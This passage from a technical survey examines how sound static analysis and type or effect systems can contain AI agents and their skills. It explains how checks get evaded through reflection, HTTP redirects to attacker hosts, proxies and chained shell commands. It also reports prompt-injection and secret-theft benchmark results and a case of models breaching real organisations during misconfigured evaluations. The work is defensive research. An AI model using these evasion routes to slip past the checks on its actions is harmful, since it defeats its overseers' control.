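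Theorem 4.9 in Bhardwaj's paper is the counterpart of Metere's Theorem 1. Write I(r) for the level that the analysis infers for resource r, and D(r) for the level that the skill declares. If I(r) ⊑ D(r) for all eight resources, then every access in every run stays within the declared level. For an access to r at level ℓ, the proof is the chain

ℓ ⊑ I(r) ⊑ D(r).

The step on the right is again the check. The step on the left requires the inferred level to cover everything the skill can do, and the argument for it has a gap. SkillFortify infers levels from patterns in the skill's text. A web address raises the network to at least READ, and words such as POST or DELETE, which request changes on a server, raise it to WRITE. A shell command raises the shell to WRITE. According to a supporting lemma, each rule assigns a high enough level to every state that matches its pattern. The theorem requires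 the stronger claim that every access in every run triggers a rule. The unchecked fetch.py contains no web address, only a variable that will hold one, so a rule that looks for addresses will not detect its network use.

Bhardwaj concedes that the guarantee covers only the behaviours in the tool's catalogue, which is necessarily incomplete. He adds that skills that build addresses or commands at run time may need dynamic analysis, which observes the program as it executes. He contrasts the tool with Astrée, an abstract interpreter used on the flight software of the Airbus A380, and does not claim that the tool matches Astrée's record of missing nothing.

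Bhardwaj's benchmark has 270 malicious and 270 benign skills, and SkillFortify raised no false alarms. Its reported F1 score of 96.15%, which combines precision with the share of malicious skills found, implies that it missed 20 of the malicious ones. A skill can do harm within the permissions it declares, so a miss does not by itself contradict the theorem. However, Bhardwaj attributes the misses to the incomplete catalogue.

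## Where the analysis of real scripts loses its guarantee

The checked version of fetch.py is easy to analyse because each of its effects comes from a call to a well-known library function, and the analyser can summarise every argument. Published scripts also run code that their text does not contain, start other programs, and call libraries whose behaviour is hard to summarise. At each such point a sound analyser must return ⊤, "any effect is possible", unless it has reliable information from elsewhere. No useful manifest permits every effect, so a single ⊤ makes even a harmless script fail the check. Most tools avoid these rejections by ignoring the difficult construct, so the soundness theorem no longer applies to them.

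### Code that is not in the text

Python's eval and exec functions run a string as code. If the string comes from the model or from a web page, the only sound result is ⊤. Metere applies ⊤ to the whole script rather than just the line with the eval, which is correct because the new code can redefine functions that other lines call.

An analyser can do better if it has a precise summary of the string, because it can then analyse the code that the string may contain. Vincenzo Arceri and Isabella Mastroeni published a sound method for this in 2020. The method is still far from routine, and at a seminar in October 2025 Arceri described its integration into LiSA, a library for building analysers, as future work (Ferrara, Hadarean and colleagues, *Sound Static Program Analysis in Modern Software Engineering*, the seminar's report).

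Some functions run code without looking as if they do. Python's pickle.load restores objects from a file, and the file can specify any function for Python to call during loading. It is therefore wrong to summarize pickle.load as only reading a file.

Reflection means that a program looks up its own parts by name while it runs. The following lines run a shell command, although the text "os.system" does not appear in them:

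```
name = "sys" + "tem"
run  = getattr(os, name)
run(command)
```

An analyser that tracks strings finds that `name` is "system" and records that the script starts a process. If `name` came from a settings file instead, the analyser would summarise it as "any string", and `run` could be any function in Python's `os` module. Some of those functions delete files or start programs, so the answer is again ⊤.

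Dynamic imports raise the same problem for whole modules, because a script can compute the name of the module it loads. Even an ordinary import depends on more than the script's text. When Python runs fetch.py, it looks for the requests library in the script's own folder first, so it loads a file called requests.py from that folder instead of the library. A newer version of the library than the one described in the analyser's table may also behave differently.

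Metere expects that rejecting such scripts will do little harm. He says that reflection is rare in well-curated skills and that nobody should try to formally verify a skill whose purpose is to run code. He takes the first claim from an evaluation in an earlier paper and gives no count. The claim is plausible for eval in the scripts themselves, but large Python libraries use getattr all the time. If the analyser followed every call into a library's source, it would soon reach ⊤ even for scripts that contain no reflection of their own. In practice it has to stop at the library's boundary and trust a summary.

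### Programs and libraries outside the script

A script's effects include those of any program it starts. In Metere's method, the script inherits the other program's effects if that program belongs to the skill and has been analysed, and otherwise gets ⊤. This rule is sound but strict for scripts that call common tools. The version-control program git can run scripts, called hooks, that a user has stored in a project folder. A correct summary of "git pull" must therefore allow for any effect unless something rules out hooks. If the command goes through a shell, the analyser must also show that no argument can contain a second command.

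Pandey and colleagues found evidence of possible shell access in half of the skill listings they scanned. If all that evidence were correct and came from scripts, the strict rule would reject about half of all skills until somebody analysed or summarised the programs they start. The true share is probably lower, because the scanner can be wrong and some commands come from the model rather than a script. Metere does not report how many real skills his method rejects.

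Native extensions are parts of a library written in a language such as C and compiled to machine code. An analyser for Python cannot read them, so it must either return ⊤ or rely on a summary. It cannot return ⊤ every time, because Python's own functions for opening files and network connections also ultimately call compiled code. Every practical analysis of Python therefore relies on some summaries it has not derived.

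A summary can be wrong even for a very common function. Metere summarises requests.get(u) as contact with the host in u, but the requests library follows redirects by default. Suppose a script requests https://example.com/go without setting allow_redirects=False, and the server redirects it to https://attacker.net/x. The library then contacts attacker.net, although the analyser reported only example.com and the check against D passed. The owner of example.com could arrange this, and so could an outsider if the site has a page that redirects visitors to any address given in the link.

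The transfer function for this call does not satisfy the last section's condition, f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f♯(a)), so the induction behind Theorem 1 fails at that line. A correct summary would be "any host" unless the script switches redirects off. With that summary, the analysis would reject many ordinary scripts. Switching redirects off makes more work for the script's author, because many sites redirect for harmless reasons, for instance from example.com to www.example.com. The script then has to follow redirects in its own code and test each new host first.

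### Deliberate unsoundness

Designers of analysers have long known about these problems. In 2015 Benjamin Livshits and nine other researchers wrote in a short manifesto, *In Defense of Soundiness*, that every realistic whole-program analyser they knew of made some unsound choices on purpose. Treating features such as reflection in Java or eval in JavaScript soundly would make the analysis too imprecise or too slow to be useful. They proposed the word *soundy* for an analysis that treats most of a language soundly and a few specified features unsoundly, and they asked authors to list those features.

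This compromise is sensible for ordinary bug-finding, because programmers seldom hide bugs inside reflective calls and a tool that finds most bugs is worth having. But someone writing a hostile skill can read the list of omitted features and use one of them. An honest author's script may also contain such a feature, and the tool will not report the effects that feature allows. A soundy analyser can become sound again by rejecting every script in which an omitted feature may occur, but only if it detects those features reliably. The three lines with getattr show that searching for suspicious names is not enough.

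The seminar in October 2025 brought together 36 researchers from universities and industry. Ferrara and colleagues write that sound analysis is now indispensable in safety-critical embedded systems but little used in desktop and web software. Many companies still rely on shallow analyses of syntax, which miss serious flaws. The report lists scripting languages such as Python and systems written in several languages among the difficulties. A typical skill presents both, since it may combine Python, shell commands and instructions in prose. The participants picked four open problems: setting common standards for the parts of analysers, explaining results to developers, combining analysis with language models, and getting developers to use analysis earlier.

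Theorem 1 needs an estimate that covers every effect, and Semgrep, CodeQL and Pyright do not supply one, even with an added table that links library functions to capabilities. Metere suggests building his method on one of these tools, which he describes as mature engines for data-flow analysis and abstract interpretation, and treats writing the table as the remaining work. According to its documentation, Semgrep does not guarantee soundness and ignores what eval-like functions do to the program's state. CodeQL queries a database of facts about a program and can find only the flows that the database and CodeQL's libraries represent. Pyright checks Python's type annotations, which do not describe effects, and it lets a value of unknown type through almost everywhere. All three tools are still useful for finding mistakes.

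### Metere's default implementation

The gap is wider in the default version of Metere's own framework, which uses regular expressions. When a pattern for eval, exec, dynamic import or a similar construct matches, the scanner returns ⊤. Metere concludes that its verdict is "conservative by construction".

In the proof of Theorem 1, an analyser that reports effects within D has thereby shown that the script contains no reflection that a run can reach. A full abstract interpreter can show this because it has a rule for every construct of the language. A pattern search cannot, because a failed match shows only that certain text is absent. For example, a scanner that searches for the name os.system will not find it in the three lines above. Adding a pattern for getattr would catch that example, but it would also reject many harmless scripts and miss Python's other ways of looking up a function.

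Metere's framework has 53 automated tests, which cover pattern matches, signatures and tampering with the evidence files. They are evidence that the code does what its author intended, but they cannot show that the lists are complete.

The runtime repeats the scan each time it loads a skill and compares the result with a signed record. This protects against changes made after signing, but not against an effect the first scan missed, because the second scan uses the same patterns. Once a skill reaches the level that Metere calls FORMAL, the runtime no longer requires a person to confirm irreversible actions that the manifest allows, so an error in the analysis would remove a human check from a skill that needed it.

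### Why SkillFortify missed 20 malicious skills

Bhardwaj's evaluation of SkillFortify shows how little a soundness theorem may say about a detection rate. On his benchmark of 540 generated skills in three formats, half of them malicious, the tool counted a skill as malicious if it reported at least one finding of medium severity or higher. It raised no false alarms, so its precision P was 100%. Its recall R, the share of malicious skills it found, follows from the F1 score:

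F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

With P = 1 and F1 = 0.9615, this gives

R = 0.9615 / (2 − 0.9615) ≈ 0.926.

SkillFortify thus found 250 of the 270 malicious skills. Bhardwaj breaks the results down by type of attack:

| Type of attack | Skills | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency confusion | 8 | 8 |
| Typosquatting | 8 | 4 |
| Prompt injection | 24 | 3 |
| Sending data out over HTTP | 30 | 2 |
| Sending data out over DNS | 18 | 1 |
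| Credential theft | 30 | 1 |
| Encoded or disguised payloads | 26 | 1 |
| Six other types | 126 | 0 |

The first two rows account for 12 of the misses. In dependency confusion, an attacker publishes a package under the name of a company's private package so that the installer fetches the wrong one. In typosquatting, the name closely resembles that of a popular package. Nobody can recognise either attack reliably from the skill's contents alone, because both depend on what other packages exist. The three missed prompt injections work by persuading the model, which a summary of what code can access does not describe. None of these 15 misses is evidence against the theorem.

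The other five are more awkward, since the lattice is meant to describe access such as stealing credentials and sending data out. Bhardwaj attributes most of the misses outside the first two rows to the format of the skill. His recall figures imply that 14 of the 20 missed skills were configurations for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to external tools. These files often contain little more than a command and its arguments, so the patterns have little text to match.

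A file in that format makes the runtime start a program. If nobody has analysed the program, a sound analyser has to return ⊤, which in SkillFortify's lattice would mean ADMIN for all eight resources. SkillFortify's rule for a shell command raises only the shell level, although the program that the shell starts may read files and use the network. Unless another pattern matches, the inferred levels are too low.

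The reason, which Bhardwaj acknowledges, is that SkillFortify builds no map of the order in which a program can execute its instructions. He calls it sound only with respect to the operations it extracts from a skill's text. On that reading, the theorem guarantees that the extracted operations are within the declared levels, but it does not cover the operations the tool misses, which are the ones a user wants to know about.

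The evaluation also tested whether information-flow analysis, which follows data from a source such as a password file to a destination such as a web server, would find attacks that the patterns missed. It found none. Its rule fired 44 times, always on a skill that a pattern had already flagged. Bhardwaj reports this as a negative result, although the paper's introduction still claims a benefit. He says the cause could be the technique or the benchmark, but it could also be the way the rule was written. As his section on the analysis describes it, the rule checks for base64, a standard text encoding, together with access to an outside host, but doesn't establish that the encoded data reaches that host. The result is therefore weak evidence about methods that actually track data.

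The absence of false alarms warrants similar caution. Bhardwaj credits it to the theorem in one passage, but in the next he correctly says that a sound analysis tends to produce more false alarms. His benign skills came from a generator designed to leave out suspicious patterns. Real skills often start interpreters and contact servers for legitimate reasons, and he accepts that they would be a harder test. His confidence intervals (88.8% to 95.2% for recall and 0% to 1.4% for the false alarm rate) account for the limited size of the benchmark but not for the difference between generated and real skills.

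### Analysers built for agent programs

Scripts are only part of an agent. The surrounding program often uses a framework, a library that supplies the loop of model calls and tool calls, and the framework hides connections from a general-purpose analyser. For example, a developer may mark a function as a tool in one file, and the framework calls it later when the model outputs its name, so the source contains no direct call. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agents Do Not Stop* that CodeQL and Semgrep do not model such connections.

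*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, presents AgentSecGraph, an analyser that recovers some of them. It starts from sensitive operations, such as running a command or writing a file, and traces back where their values came from. Cui gives an example of three tools that a search for dangerous functions would treat alike, because they all call the same command function. In the first, an argument from the model reaches the command. In the second, a constant overwrites the argument before it gets there. In the third, the argument must be on a list of permitted values.

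Cui ran the tool on 67 agent projects with 37,542 source files. In about 51 minutes, it found 23,866 sensitive operations. For 9,821 of them (41%), it found evidence that an outside value might influence the operation. The rate was 84% for writing files and 2% for controlling a browser. The tool found a possible safeguard for 13% of the operations.

These percentages cover only what the tool could detect. Cui says that the analysis is local and unsound, and that reflection and registering tools at run time leave gaps. The word "may" in its output therefore has a weaker meaning than in a sound analysis. AgentSecGraph reports that a value may influence an operation when it has found evidence that it does. A sound analyser reports this whenever it cannot rule the influence out, so it would have to flag any of the remaining 14,045 operations that it could not clear. The weaker evidence still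 helps a reviewer decide where to look first, but it cannot show that an operation is safe.

Hou and colleagues built their own analyser, IAL-Scan, to find loops in which an agent can call the model or its tools repeatedly without an effective limit. In one project, a loop continued as long as the model's output included another web search request. The tool translates programs written for eight frameworks into a common form and checks whether a limit covers each such loop. It reported 74 loops in 6,549 repositories, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. This gives a precision of 92%, which does not measure how many loops the tool missed. The tool resolves names by lightweight methods and does not try to work out everything a variable could refer to. The property suits formal methods well because whether the code has a limit does not depend on how the model behaves.

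Hou and colleagues mention a method by Adam and others that is closer to containment. It summarises the effects of an agent's tools from their source code and checks whether the agent uses a sandbox, a restricted environment for running code.

### Analysers that use a language model

Writing summaries for thousands of library functions is slow, but a language model can do much of it. Hou and colleagues cite systems in which models infer specifications for an analyser, write its queries or coordinate a search for vulnerabilities. Whether the resulting analysis can be sound depends on how the analyser uses the model's answers.

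If a model writes the summary of requests.get, it may omit redirects, as a person might. If the analyser accepts the summary, every later result about that function has the same error. The skill's author could also influence the model, for example by stating in a script comment that a function has no effects. Bhardwaj makes a similar objection to scanners that rely on a model's verdict.

The model can be harmless if the analyser checks its answers or if a bad answer can only reduce precision. For the script that saves an article page by page, the analyser needs a summary of the loop that stays true on every pass. A model could propose ".cache/, then digits, then .html" as the pattern for the paths. The analyser would check this by running its own transfer function once and comparing the results. If the proposal failed the check, the analyser could go back to ordinary widening. A model could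 also suggest which variables to track together, such as A and B in the loop that interval analysis could not handle. A poor suggestion would cause a false alarm but never a missed effect.

The analyser ABSINT-AI stays sound by restricting the model's role in the analysis. Agentic Interpretation also uses a model in the analysis but does not claim soundness. A tool without a soundness guarantee may still find more real faults than a sound one that returns ⊤ for half the scripts, but its clean results are not proofs.

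### What the proof assumes about the computer

Even a flawless analysis of a script covers only the script's instructions, and their outcome also depends on how the computer is set up. The requests library checks the environment variables for a proxy, an intermediate server that forwards traffic. If HTTPS_PROXY is set to the address of another machine, the checked version of fetch.py connects to that machine, although the only host in its code is example.com. If the skill's folder is in a directory that a cloud service synchronises, every file written to .cache is also copied off the computer. The analyser would report the same effects with or without the proxy or the synchronisation.

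A theorem about a script therefore has the form "if the environment behaves as modelled, every effect belongs to D". Metere assumes that the runtime is correct and leaves a verified runtime to future work. Bhardwaj assumes a perfect sandbox, in which a skill can never reach a resource without a capability for it. His runtime confinement theorem specifies what the sandbox would have to guarantee, but the first version of SkillFortify does not include such a sandbox.

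Source code seldom contains the facts needed to check these assumptions. Cui's analyser looked for explicit evidence of the privileges each operation runs with and found none for any of the 23,866 operations. The account an agent runs under, the folders it can open and the networks it can reach are usually set at installation and can change later without any change to the code.

Mistakes of this kind happen even during tests for danger. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. A proof that an agent contacts only hosts on a test network would not prevent such a breach if the test network were connected to the internet.

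## Effect systems and type-checking the code a model writes

An analyser for Python has to infer a script's effects because the language does not record them. Some languages include effects in their types. A function's type then lists the effects the function may have, and this list stays with the function when the program passes it around. The compiler rejects a program that could have effects its type does not allow.

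### How an effect system works

A type describes the kind of value that an expression produces, such as a number or text. An *effect system* also describes the effects that computing the value may have. John Lucassen and David Gifford published an influential one in 1988 for finding parts of a program that could safely run in parallel. The same kind of rules can also limit what a program does to a computer.

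The conclusions of an effect system have the form

Γ ⊢ e : τ & φ.

This means that if the variables have the types listed in Γ, the expression e produces a value of type τ and has no effects outside the set φ. Four rules are enough for a very small language, in which λx. e stands for the function that takes x and returns e.

| Rule | What must hold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Variable | Γ lists x with type τ | x : τ & ∅ |
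| Function | e : τ₂ & φ, once Γ also lists x with type τ₁ | λx. e : (τ₁ →φ τ₂) & ∅ |
| Application | e₁ : (τ₁ →φ τ₂) & φ₁ and e₂ : τ₁ & φ₂ | e₁ e₂ : τ₂ & φ₁ ∪ φ₂ ∪ φ |
| Larger effect | e : τ & φ and φ ⊆ φ′ | e : τ & φ′ |

Defining a function has no effects because its body does not run yet, so the function rule records the body's effects on the arrow in the function's type. For each call, the application rule combines those effects with any effects of evaluating the function and its argument.

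Suppose that fetch has the type Address →{net} Text and save has the type Text →{write} Unit. (Unit is the result type of a function that returns nothing useful.) The rules then give a type to a function that downloads a page and saves it:

| Expression | Type | Effect | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | Address | ∅ | variable |
| fetch u | Text | {net} | application |
| save (fetch u) | Unit | {net, write} | application |
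| λu. save (fetch u) | Address →{net, write} Unit | ∅ | function |

The rule that allows a larger effect matters when two branches of a program meet. If the program saves the page only when the user has asked for a copy, one branch has the effect {write} and the other has the empty effect, ∅. The usual rule for conditionals requires both branches to have the same effect, so the compiler raises ∅ to {write}, which is less precise but still true.

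An effect system should come with a soundness theorem, which states that if the rules give e the effect φ, no run of e has an effect outside φ. The usual proof shows that each step of execution leaves an expression of the same type whose effects are no larger than before. To check containment, we then only need to check that φ ⊆ D. The labels in this example are too coarse for that comparison, because the summarising skill's D names a host and particular folders. The systems described below all need some way to be more specific.

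### Types as summaries

Effect systems are closely related to abstract interpretation. The type Int stands for the set of all integers, much as an interval stands for a set of numbers. The rule for a larger effect uses the order ⊑ on summaries, and the union in the application rule is a join.

In practice, the two methods differ mainly in how they treat functions. An effect system summarises each function once, in its type, and checks every call against that summary. An abstract interpreter usually tracks values through the whole program. This can show that a branch never runs, which simple types cannot, but it also requires computing which functions a variable may hold.

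*Abstract Interpretation of Temporal Safety Effects of Higher Order Programs* (Nicola, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) combines abstract interpretation with an effect system to check the order of effects. A set such as {read, net} cannot express the policy "no network contact after reading a private file", because the policy allows each effect by itself. The judgements have the form Γ; φ ⊢ e : τ & φ′, where φ describes the events before e runs and φ′ the events up to when e finishes. The user supplies the policy as an automaton, a small machine that changes state with each event, and the analysis tries to show that no run of the program reaches the automaton's error state.

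Their automata can also count, so in one example the analysis proves that an auction program never pays more refunds than there were losing bids. The prototype verified 21 of 23 benchmarks, against 18 for the best of the four older tools that Nicola and colleagues adapted for comparison. The benchmarks are short programs in a language like OCaml, so they are weak evidence of how the analysis would perform on ordinary agent code. But the order of effects matters a great deal for agents, and a plain effect set does not record it.

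### Checking each program just before it runs

An analyser that runs before deployment has to return ⊤ for code that the model writes during a run, because that code does not exist yet. Once the model has written the code, the runtime can check it before running it.

Zhou and colleagues built ELBA on this idea. It uses Haskell, a language in which any function that performs input or output has a result type marked IO. ELBA provides a function called agent, which takes a prompt and a list of definitions and returns a value of whatever type the surrounding code expects. Each call proceeds as follows:

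1. ELBA sends the model the prompt, the definitions and the expected type.
2. The model returns a Haskell program, and the compiler checks it against that type.
3. If the check fails, ELBA sends the error message to the model, which tries again. No part of the rejected program has run.
4. If the check succeeds, the Haskell interpreter runs the program, and its result becomes the result of the call.

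The simplest example is a calculator for which the model must write a program of type Int. Suppose a user asks it to delete all files on the server and then compute a factorial, and the model writes a program that does both. That program has type IO Int instead of Int, so the compiler rejects it. The type alone enforces the policy, so the developer doesn't need a list of forbidden commands.

Zhou and colleagues go somewhat too far when they conclude that the calculator could safely be a public web service. A Haskell expression of type Int can still divide by zero, although they say that the type also excludes exceptions. It can also run forever, so a public service would need a time limit. The type doesn't keep the user's question private either. ELBA has to send the prompt to the model, and if an outside company runs the model, the type does not record that network traffic. Haskell also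 has functions, such as unsafePerformIO, that hide effects from the types, so the compiler has to check generated code in a restricted mode called Safe Haskell, which excludes them.

An agent that helps with research needs some effects. The second example searches the literature and writes a bibliography, under the policy that every entry in the file must come from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. The agent receives three functions, which search DBLP, fetch an entry and append an entry to the file. Two features of their types enforce the policy:

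- Fetching returns a value of type Trusted Bib, and appending accepts only values of this type. The library hides the operation that creates such values, so generated code cannot turn its own text into a trusted entry.
- All three functions use a custom effect, BibIO, and the generated program must have the type BibIO. Haskell's ordinary function for writing files has the effect IO, so a program that calls it fails the check.

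Within these limits the model can write any code that has no other effects, such as code that sorts the results by year and keeps only the earliest paper. A single tool that fetches an entry and immediately appends it would enforce the same policy without types, but the model would have to look through the entries one by one to find the earliest.

In a test with 100 topics, a conventional agent with web search got the authors, year or DOI wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations, and ELBA in none of 925. Both used Sonnet 5. The comparison does not isolate the effect of type-checking, because the conventional agent wrote the entries itself, while ELBA copied them from a database. A tool that fetches an entry and appends it in one step would probably also have made none of these errors. The types also do not check whether a paper is relevant to the topic.

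### Tokens for files

The third example limits access to files. To name a file, generated code needs a value of type `Path`, not a path written as text. A `Path` works as a token for one folder and everything inside it. The runtime supplies a token for a starting folder, and the operator `//` narrows it, so `root // "input.txt"` is a token for one file in that folder.

A call that tries to read the text "/etc/passwd" fails the type check, because text is not a Path. The expression root // "../SKILL.md" passes, because any text may follow the operator. At run time, // resolves the path, including any symbolic links, and rejects the result if it is outside the folder. The unchecked version of fetch.py, which joined ".cache/" to text from the model, would be harmless with such tokens. The abstract interpreter had to prove in advance that the text could not lead out of the folder, whereas here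 a run-time test catches the attempt.

There may still be a gap between when // resolves a path and when the library opens the file, during which another program could replace a folder with a symbolic link. The generated code cannot do this, because it can only read, write and list files, but the library's developers have to consider it.

Zhou and colleagues contrast these tokens with permission rules that match the text of shell commands. They cite a March 2026 bug report about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had begun to check only the first of several commands joined by &&. Such a rule also cannot detect what a short Python program inside a command will do.

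### The soundness theorem

ELBA's guarantee covers whole agents, including programs that call the model again. Let traces(e) be the set of all traces that a program e can produce. A *type system property* for a type t is a statement P about sets of traces that holds for every program of that type:

if ⊢ e : t, then P(traces(e)).

For the type BibIO, P might be "every entry written to the file came from DBLP". The theorem is that every type system property of the original language still holds when the language is extended with calls to a model.

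The proof, as mentioned earlier, replaces each call to the model with ordinary code. The difficulty is that a generated program may contain further calls. Let aₙ be the ordinary code that replaces a call whose nesting limit is n. Then

a₀ = Nothing,

aₙ₊₁ = run p′ if the generated program p has the expected type, and Nothing otherwise,

where p′ is p with each call of limit m replaced by aₘ. The calls inside p have limits of at most n, so the definition of aₙ₊₁ uses only code that is already defined. With a limit of 2, the first generated program may contain calls of limit 1, whose programs may contain calls of limit 0, which return Nothing. Each replacement has the same type as the call, and an induction on n shows that it leaves the traces unchanged. The property P therefore carries over to the agent.

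The expected type also passes down to nested calls. An agent of type BibIO can ask the model for a program with fewer permissions, such as one that only computes a number, but it cannot ask for one of type IO, which would have more permissions.

The theorem shows that the agent inherits the language's guarantees, but it adds no new ones. A separate argument is needed to show that BibIO enforces the DBLP policy, and Zhou and colleagues give an informal one based on the library's design. Parts of a policy that depend on run-time checks, such as the path check in //, hold only if the code that performs those checks is correct.

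### Capture sets and classified data

Effect systems have existed for decades, but few widely used languages have adopted them. One obstacle is the notation. A function such as map, which applies another function to every element of a list, has whatever effects that other function has. Its type therefore needs a variable for the unknown effect, and so does the type of nearly every function that takes a function as an argument.

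Scala 3 has an experimental feature called *capture checking* that avoids most of this notation. Here a capability is an ordinary value that permits an action, such as an object for writing to a particular file, and a value's type lists the capabilities it can reach. If `notes` is such an object, a function that takes text and writes it to that file has the type `String ->{notes} Unit`. The set in braces is the *capture set*. A function with an empty capture set, such as `String -> Int`, is *pure*: it cannot write a file, contact a host or have any other effect that requires a capability. The type of `map` does not have to change, because the existing notation already lets its argument capture any capability. In *What's in the Box*, Xu, Bračevac and colleagues (2025) converted Scala's whole collections library, about 30,000 lines, and changed less than 5% of them.

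*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses capture checking to control agents. The model sends Scala code to the paper's system, TACIT, through an ordinary tool call, so existing agents can use it without modification. TACIT runs the code only if it passes the compiler's checks. The code can reach files, programs and the network only through TACIT's library. To use files, for example, it requests access to one folder and receives a capability that works only inside the block of code that requested it. The compiler rejects code that would carry the capability out of that block.

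TACIT's most distinctive feature protects private data even from the model that writes the code. When the code reads a file in a protected folder, it gets a value of type `Classified[String]` instead of plain text. Code can process the contents with map, but map accepts only pure functions:

```
secret.map(s => s.length)         // accepted
secret.map(s => notes.write(s))   // rejected
```

The compiler rejects the second line because the function captures `notes`. The result of the first line is classified, so the model cannot read even the length. If the code prints a classified value, the user sees the contents on a separate channel, and the model receives only "Classified(****)". For work that needs a language model, such as summarising a contract, the code can pass the classified text to a second model that the user trusts, typically one on the user's computer. The second model has no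 tools, so an instruction planted in the contract might spoil the summary but could not make that model send anything.

All of this depends on types that never omit a capability, and several features of ordinary Scala can cause such omissions. TACIT therefore compiles generated code in *safe mode*, which forbids unchecked type casts, a module of explicitly unsafe operations, annotations that switch off checks, and reflection, so the getattr trick has no counterpart. Safe mode also requires capture checking and strict null handling, and it lets code use global functions and objects only if they are safe themselves. Library authors can exempt a module that uses unsafe features internally, such as a cache, but must then establish its safety by other means. Exceptions need separate treatment because division by zero can happen in any code and an error message might reveal a secret. TACIT catches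 them and turns them into ordinary values, which the program can then wrap as classified.

The trusted base consists of the Scala compiler, TACIT's library, the runtime that executes the checked code and the second model, if there is one. The theory behind the compiler has been partly proved. Xu and colleagues used Lean to prove that a small core language is type-sound and that capabilities cannot escape from their blocks. They proved on paper that a model of the notation programmers use translates correctly into that core. These proofs do not cover the compiler's code. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that safe mode delivers the properties it promises. TACIT's guarantee is therefore less firmly established than ELBA's substitution theorem, although ELBA also relies on an unverified compiler.

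### What the TACIT experiments measured

The main safety test used a software project with a folder of API keys and other secrets. Odersky and colleagues paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 planted instructions, then added 11 requests in which the user asked for secrets directly or pretended to have authority. Two models attempted all 131 trials, once with the secrets as classified values and once with the secrets as plain text. A trial counted as secure if no secret appeared in the agent's output.

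| Model | Secrets | Planted instructions resisted | Malicious requests resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | classified | 120 of 120 | 11 of 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | plain text | 120 of 120 | 9 of 11 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | classified | 120 of 120 | 11 of 11 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | plain text | 117 of 120 | 3 of 11 |

The design predicts the perfect scores in classified mode. The trials would have exposed an obvious hole in the library, but they cannot replace a proof. They also reveal little about planted instructions, since only 3 of 240 succeeded without protection. Most of the difference between the two modes comes from the malicious requests. The protection did not prevent useful work. Sonnet completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks in classified mode and 83.3% with plain text. The researchers suggest that on the plain-text tasks it failed, Sonnet ran out of time or turns, or stopped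 to warn the user.

They also ran TACIT on the four standard parts of AgentDojo with two other models. One of 1,926 attacks counted as successful, and in that case the agent had only quoted a hotel review that contained the attacker's recommendation. They did not test the agent without the type system, so it is unclear how many attacks the type system stopped. The share of tasks completed sometimes differed widely from that of CaMeL, a 2025 defence that tracks data while a program runs, although the researchers describe the two as comparable. With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 53% of the office tasks and CaMeL 81%. With gemini-2.5-pro, TACIT completed 64% of the travel tasks and CaMeL 1%.

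In tests of TACIT, having to write typed code made little difference to how well models performed. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 programming problems from real projects, MiniMax M2.5 solved 125 with TACIT and 130 without it. The τ²-bench results may owe more to clearly typed tools than to capabilities. The sample tool signatures in the paper take only identifiers, places and dates, so the main demand on the model there was probably to write correct Scala.

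### LACUNA: a gap in the program that the model fills

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from largely the same group, goes further by making the generated code part of the running program. A programmer writes `agent[T](task)` wherever the program needs a value of type `T`. When execution reaches that point, the model supplies code, and the compiler checks it as if a person had written it there. The code can use every variable and function available at that point and can contain further calls to the model.

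The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. Suppose the model has to subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new number, but its last line returns a string instead. An ordinary Python program would subtract the 50 before the error appeared. LACUNA rejects the code before any of it runs, so the balance stays at 100. This protects only against errors the compiler can find. Code that passes the check but fails while running, perhaps because a website is unavailable, may still leave the work half done.

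LACUNA's types do not limit nested calls. Instead, the runtime counts the depth and stops at a cap, unless the user sets none. ELBA's proof needs a limit, but the lack of one in LACUNA's types should not endanger containment, because a forbidden effect would have to occur after finitely many nested calls, and the same argument applies with a limit just above that number. An unlimited chain of calls could still cost a great deal of money.

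The results on task performance are much less favourable than TACIT's. The table compares both systems with ordinary tool calls on the two parts of τ²-bench for which both papers give separate results.

| System and model | Airline: tool calls | Airline: typed code | Retail: tool calls | Retail: typed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACIT, gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| TACIT, MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 75.1% | 77.5% |
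| TACIT, DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| LACUNA, deepseek-v4-flash | 75.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% | 58.8% |
| LACUNA, gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 56.0% | 38.0% | 52.6% | 43.9% |

Deepseek-v4-flash solved 76.0% of all 392 tasks in LACUNA's test with LACUNA and 90.0% with tool calls, a difference of about 55 tasks that Zhao and colleagues call "on par". They also say that type-checking did not reduce accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions of which the same model answered 27.1% correctly, but they report no run without type-checking there, so the claim is unsupported. The models and set-ups differ too much to attribute the whole gap between TACIT and LACUNA to types, but typed code clearly does not preserve accuracy in every design.

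LACUNA also let through 8 of 1,898 attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark. Zhao and colleagues point out that the types cannot stop a model from misusing a capability the task needs. The protection therefore depends on how narrowly the developer grants capabilities.

ELBA, TACIT and LACUNA all check code that the model writes. *LLMEffect*, by Sen, addresses the more common case of a Python program that sends data to a model and uses the answer as a database query or a shell command. The proposed types would label the data sent to the model and require certain steps before the answer may reach a dangerous operation. They would also set separate limits on an agent's productive steps and on its attempts to recover from errors. This is an early design from a student competition at the PLDI conference in June 2026, and the published summary contains no theorem or measurements.

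### Checking the whole plan first

In ELBA and LACUNA, the model can read a web page and then write more code. An instruction planted in the page can therefore influence which permitted effects occur, though it cannot cause effects that are not permitted. Some systems avoid this by having the model write its complete plan before it reads any outside data.

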